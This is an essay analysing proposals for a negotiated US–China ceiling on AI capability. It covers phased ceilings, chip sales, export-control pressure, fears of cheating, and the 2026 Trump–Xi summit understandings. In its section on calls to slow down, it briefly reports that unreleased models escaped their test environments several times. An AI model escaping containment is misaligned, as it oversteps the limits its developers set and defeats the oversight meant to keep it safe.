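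China might accept a lower ceiling for a time. For example, the American ceiling could start ten index points above the Chinese one, which is about eight months of progress at the recent rate. If the gap shrank by two points at each step, it would close after five steps. Washington would keep its lead while the inspections were untested, and Beijing would know when to expect parity. However, a later American president could refuse the last steps after China had complied for years expecting parity, so China would probably want something in return from the beginning.

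One possibility is to let Chinese companies use the best American models as customers, without receiving the weights. They would share in the economic benefits without having to build equal systems. But they could also train their own models on the outputs, a practice called distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the American advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese companies make up about half of it. Generous access might therefore erase much of the lead the United States was trying to keep. China would also depend on a service that Washington could cut off, and Friedman describes technological self-reliance as essential to the Party's idea of its own security.

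A share of the profits from AI could compensate a country for slower growth, and Plan A offers something like this to smaller states. The money would be less useful to a government that fears domination, because it could not restore a lost military position.

So far, the United States has traded China's access to AI chips for revenue, when it might have asked for restraint in AI development. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced AI chips to China if 15 per cent of the revenue went to the US Treasury, according to Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*. By December it had also approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200.

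Chip sales would still be a natural concession for the United States to offer, since Chinese officials have long complained about American export controls and Friedman considers conditional relief from them worth trying. The United States could license chips only for monitored data centres, so that each sale also brought more Chinese compute under inspection. But the offer may be losing value. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Every chip sold to China would also make a later breakout faster.

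### Pressure

Others would rather pressure China into agreeing. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* proposed limiting talks to safety while running a "maximum pressure" campaign of export controls. McGuire, who ran American AI policy towards China under President Joe Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, does not expect China to negotiate in good faith while it thinks it can catch up. He estimates that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. If China saw the gap widening and feared what American AI could do to it, it might welcome even modest limits on the United States.

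McGuire considers two alternatives. Washington could relax the controls and hope that China behaved well once it had caught up, or it could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of that crisis, after earlier negotiations had produced nothing substantive. He rejects both alternatives as gambles, the first on Chinese goodwill and the second on a disaster.

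The earlier calculation supports part of this argument. If China overestimates its chances in a race, a visibly growing gap could correct the mistake and make an agreement possible. But pressure also leads the United States to demand more influence. If stricter controls raised the American chance of winning from 80 to 90 per cent in the table's second row, China would leave the United States up to 93 per cent of the influence instead of 86, but the United States would demand 64 per cent instead of 56. Pressure therefore makes an equal ceiling harder to justify in Washington, even though it makes China readier to sign.

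Goldstein and Salib would instead use pressure to get an agreement that slows both countries. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", which means holding back China's AI development. Their phrase "trade throttling for pacing" implies that Washington would drop the threat if China agreed. This seems better suited to a moving ceiling than McGuire's plan, because it offers China a way out of second place. It would also be harder for the United States, which would have to give up its advantage just when the pressure was working.

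Such a threat has to be believable, but American chip policy has changed direction several times. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping held talks in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires licences for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and caps the compute that Chinese companies may rent. ChinaTalk estimates in *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that rented compute supplies two-fifths of China's total. The rule is much closer to throttling than the 2025 deals were. But Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), expects American policy to fall between deal-making and strict enforcement. If the Chinese government expects the same, it has reason to wait.

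China can apply pressure as well. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A threat to restrict Chinese AI would therefore also put American supplies of these materials at risk.

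It is also unclear how large a lead the United States would need before it started negotiating. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks anxiety about China would survive a larger lead because people keep finding new Chinese advantages to worry about, many of them irrelevant. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity does little for AI without advanced chips. If Qian is right, McGuire's strategy could widen the gap and still never lead to an agreement, because wanting to get ahead first would remain a reason to put one off.

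### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject all negotiated limits on AI. They argue that China favours such limits because it intends to cheat, knowing that courts will make American companies obey a treaty while the Party ensures that Chinese companies do not. They also argue that China is behind, so it gains if it can slow everyone else down while speeding itself up. They compare this strategy with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct during nuclear arms control.

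An American company that secretly broke the rules would risk lawsuits, leaks and congressional hearings, whereas a Chinese company might be acting on government orders. This difference between the two legal systems is another reason to give inspectors more access in China, but the Chinese government would probably object to unequal treatment.

Dodge and Hochberg are less persuasive when they claim that nobody can inspect or cap the inputs to AI, such as computing time and electricity. A chip does look the same whether its owner uses it for legal work or for designing a weapon, but a compute limit depends on counting chips and checking for large training runs, which is much easier than judging every use. (According to a note in the article, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this claim, based on the two authors' ideas.)

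Dodge and Hochberg also disagree with McGuire about Chinese motives, although all three favour a hard line. Dodge and Hochberg think China strongly wants arms control for AI. McGuire thinks it distrusts arms control and would view any limit on its capabilities with the same distrust. He cites Chinese military strategists who believe that Soviet concessions in such talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a similar exchange in Beijing. When its writer mentioned the long Soviet-American effort to coordinate on nuclear weapons, his Chinese counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

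Both accounts could be true of different kinds of agreement. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China can gain influence from efforts like these without accepting a binding limit on its own models. McGuire says that the Biden administration sent technical experts to the 2024 talks to discuss shared dangers, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. His account gives only one side's view, but it suggests that China wanted to discuss the gap before discussing limits.

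Official Chinese statements since then have been friendly and general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). His reported statement is compatible with a ceiling but does not commit China to one. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, told Bloomberg after the meeting that summits were unlikely to change relations substantively, and that the United States had made a fundamental choice to compete.

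### The talks so far

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Shortly before the September summit, the two countries' trade negotiators also discussed AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, described their exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the summit produced plans for a channel to report AI incidents and for what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November.

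On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the incident channel, though VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was working yet.

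After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that both presidents wanted a human involved in every major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The new understanding appears broader but is vaguer than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that it could require a commander to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

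Trump went further on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details about their content or timing, or about how they would apply to each country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

| Date | Understanding | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | How either side would check |
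| September 2026 | A channel for reporting serious AI incidents | Whether it is working |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI | Whether it will ever discuss limits |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | What counts as taking part, and how to check |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Content, timing and enforcement |

None of this limits how capable AI systems may become. Both countries can train models of any size and use them for AI research, and neither has to admit inspectors. Bessent said that the military understanding has nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy.

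The talks could still be useful without becoming a negotiation. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that experts at a Brookings Institution discussion in October suggested practical approaches to the dialogue. If neither side has to make concessions, specialists can compare their tests and agree on what counts as a serious incident. A ceiling based on test scores would need this groundwork. An incident channel might also give each government some evidence of whether the other reports bad news honestly. But China has to want such talks too, and McGuire's description of 2024 gives reason to doubt that it does.

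Friedman would start with measures like these and build on them. Governments could add visits to declared civilian data centres, joint tests for specific catastrophic abilities, and concessions that either side could reverse. Plan A would then be a distant possibility instead of a starting point. This approach is consistent with the case for small steps, but it may be too slow if AI becomes dangerous within a few years.

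Other countries may try to speed up an agreement. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency to reach an international AI pact in Manchester in November 2027, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* on the Greek site enikos.gr, which cites Politico. He would need approval from both Washington and Beijing. Trump and Xi were due to meet again before then, at the Miami G20 summit in December 2026.

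### Calls to slow down, and official refusals

Pressure for a slower pace has come mainly from inside the AI industry. Employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development after unreleased models escaped their test environments several times. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he could hardly imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and urged researchers to leave the "default path".

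Someone can support pacing without supporting a shared ceiling. In his September essay, which Qian quotes, Dario Amodei warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, whereas an equal ceiling would eventually remove it.

The Trump administration has resisted binding limits. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he also said people had to watch it carefully. He announced the joint guardrails within days. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month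 counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

The White House has asked AI companies for modest commitments. Signatories of its voluntary AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to set minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, from the Romanian outlet Mediafax. The controls are meant to stop models from gaining unexpected access to computer systems and do not restrict how capable the models are.

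Congress may try both to slow American AI companies and to tighten controls on chip sales to China. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. Together, these policies would be close to Amodei's plan. The tighter controls would also make it harder for a president to offer China chips in return for a ceiling.

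### Starting with American companies

The United States could start slowing down without Chinese consent. ChinaTalk's article argues that the country would probably keep its lead, because Chinese companies would have less American work to build on. They benefit from distillation, borrowed methods, and training data that they buy after its price has fallen. The article estimates that without these benefits China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap.

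It considers two policies. Restricting companies' compute or their use of AI in research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Delaying releases would use up less. If following the Americans saves China six months, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new material to learn from. The delay would allow more safety testing, but models would keep improving inside the companies, so it would not be a capability ceiling.

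Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, bases a similar conclusion on computing power. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China devoted half of its compute to research, the United States could match that with about an eighteenth of its own and would have 17 times as much as China left over for everything else. It could also use twice as much compute for research as China and still run far below full speed. Parrack's argument depends on export controls continuing to work and on American companies protecting their models and methods from theft.

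These arguments are good reasons to start with a domestic limit. American regulators would learn how to enforce it, and a slowdown written into law would make a later promise to China more believable than a president's word would. Such a law would also reassure Beijing more than another hotline, since a government determined to race would be unlikely to slow its own companies.

But domestic pacing also affects the bargaining, because it gives China time to catch up and requires nothing in return. The AI Futures Project expects pacing to gain the United States a year or so at most. As the American lead shrinks, Washington will face growing pressure either to speed up or to reach an agreement. If Beijing can see this, it has a reason to delay talks until it can get better terms. The United States would therefore do better to open negotiations early in a slowdown, while it still has a lead to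 bargain with.
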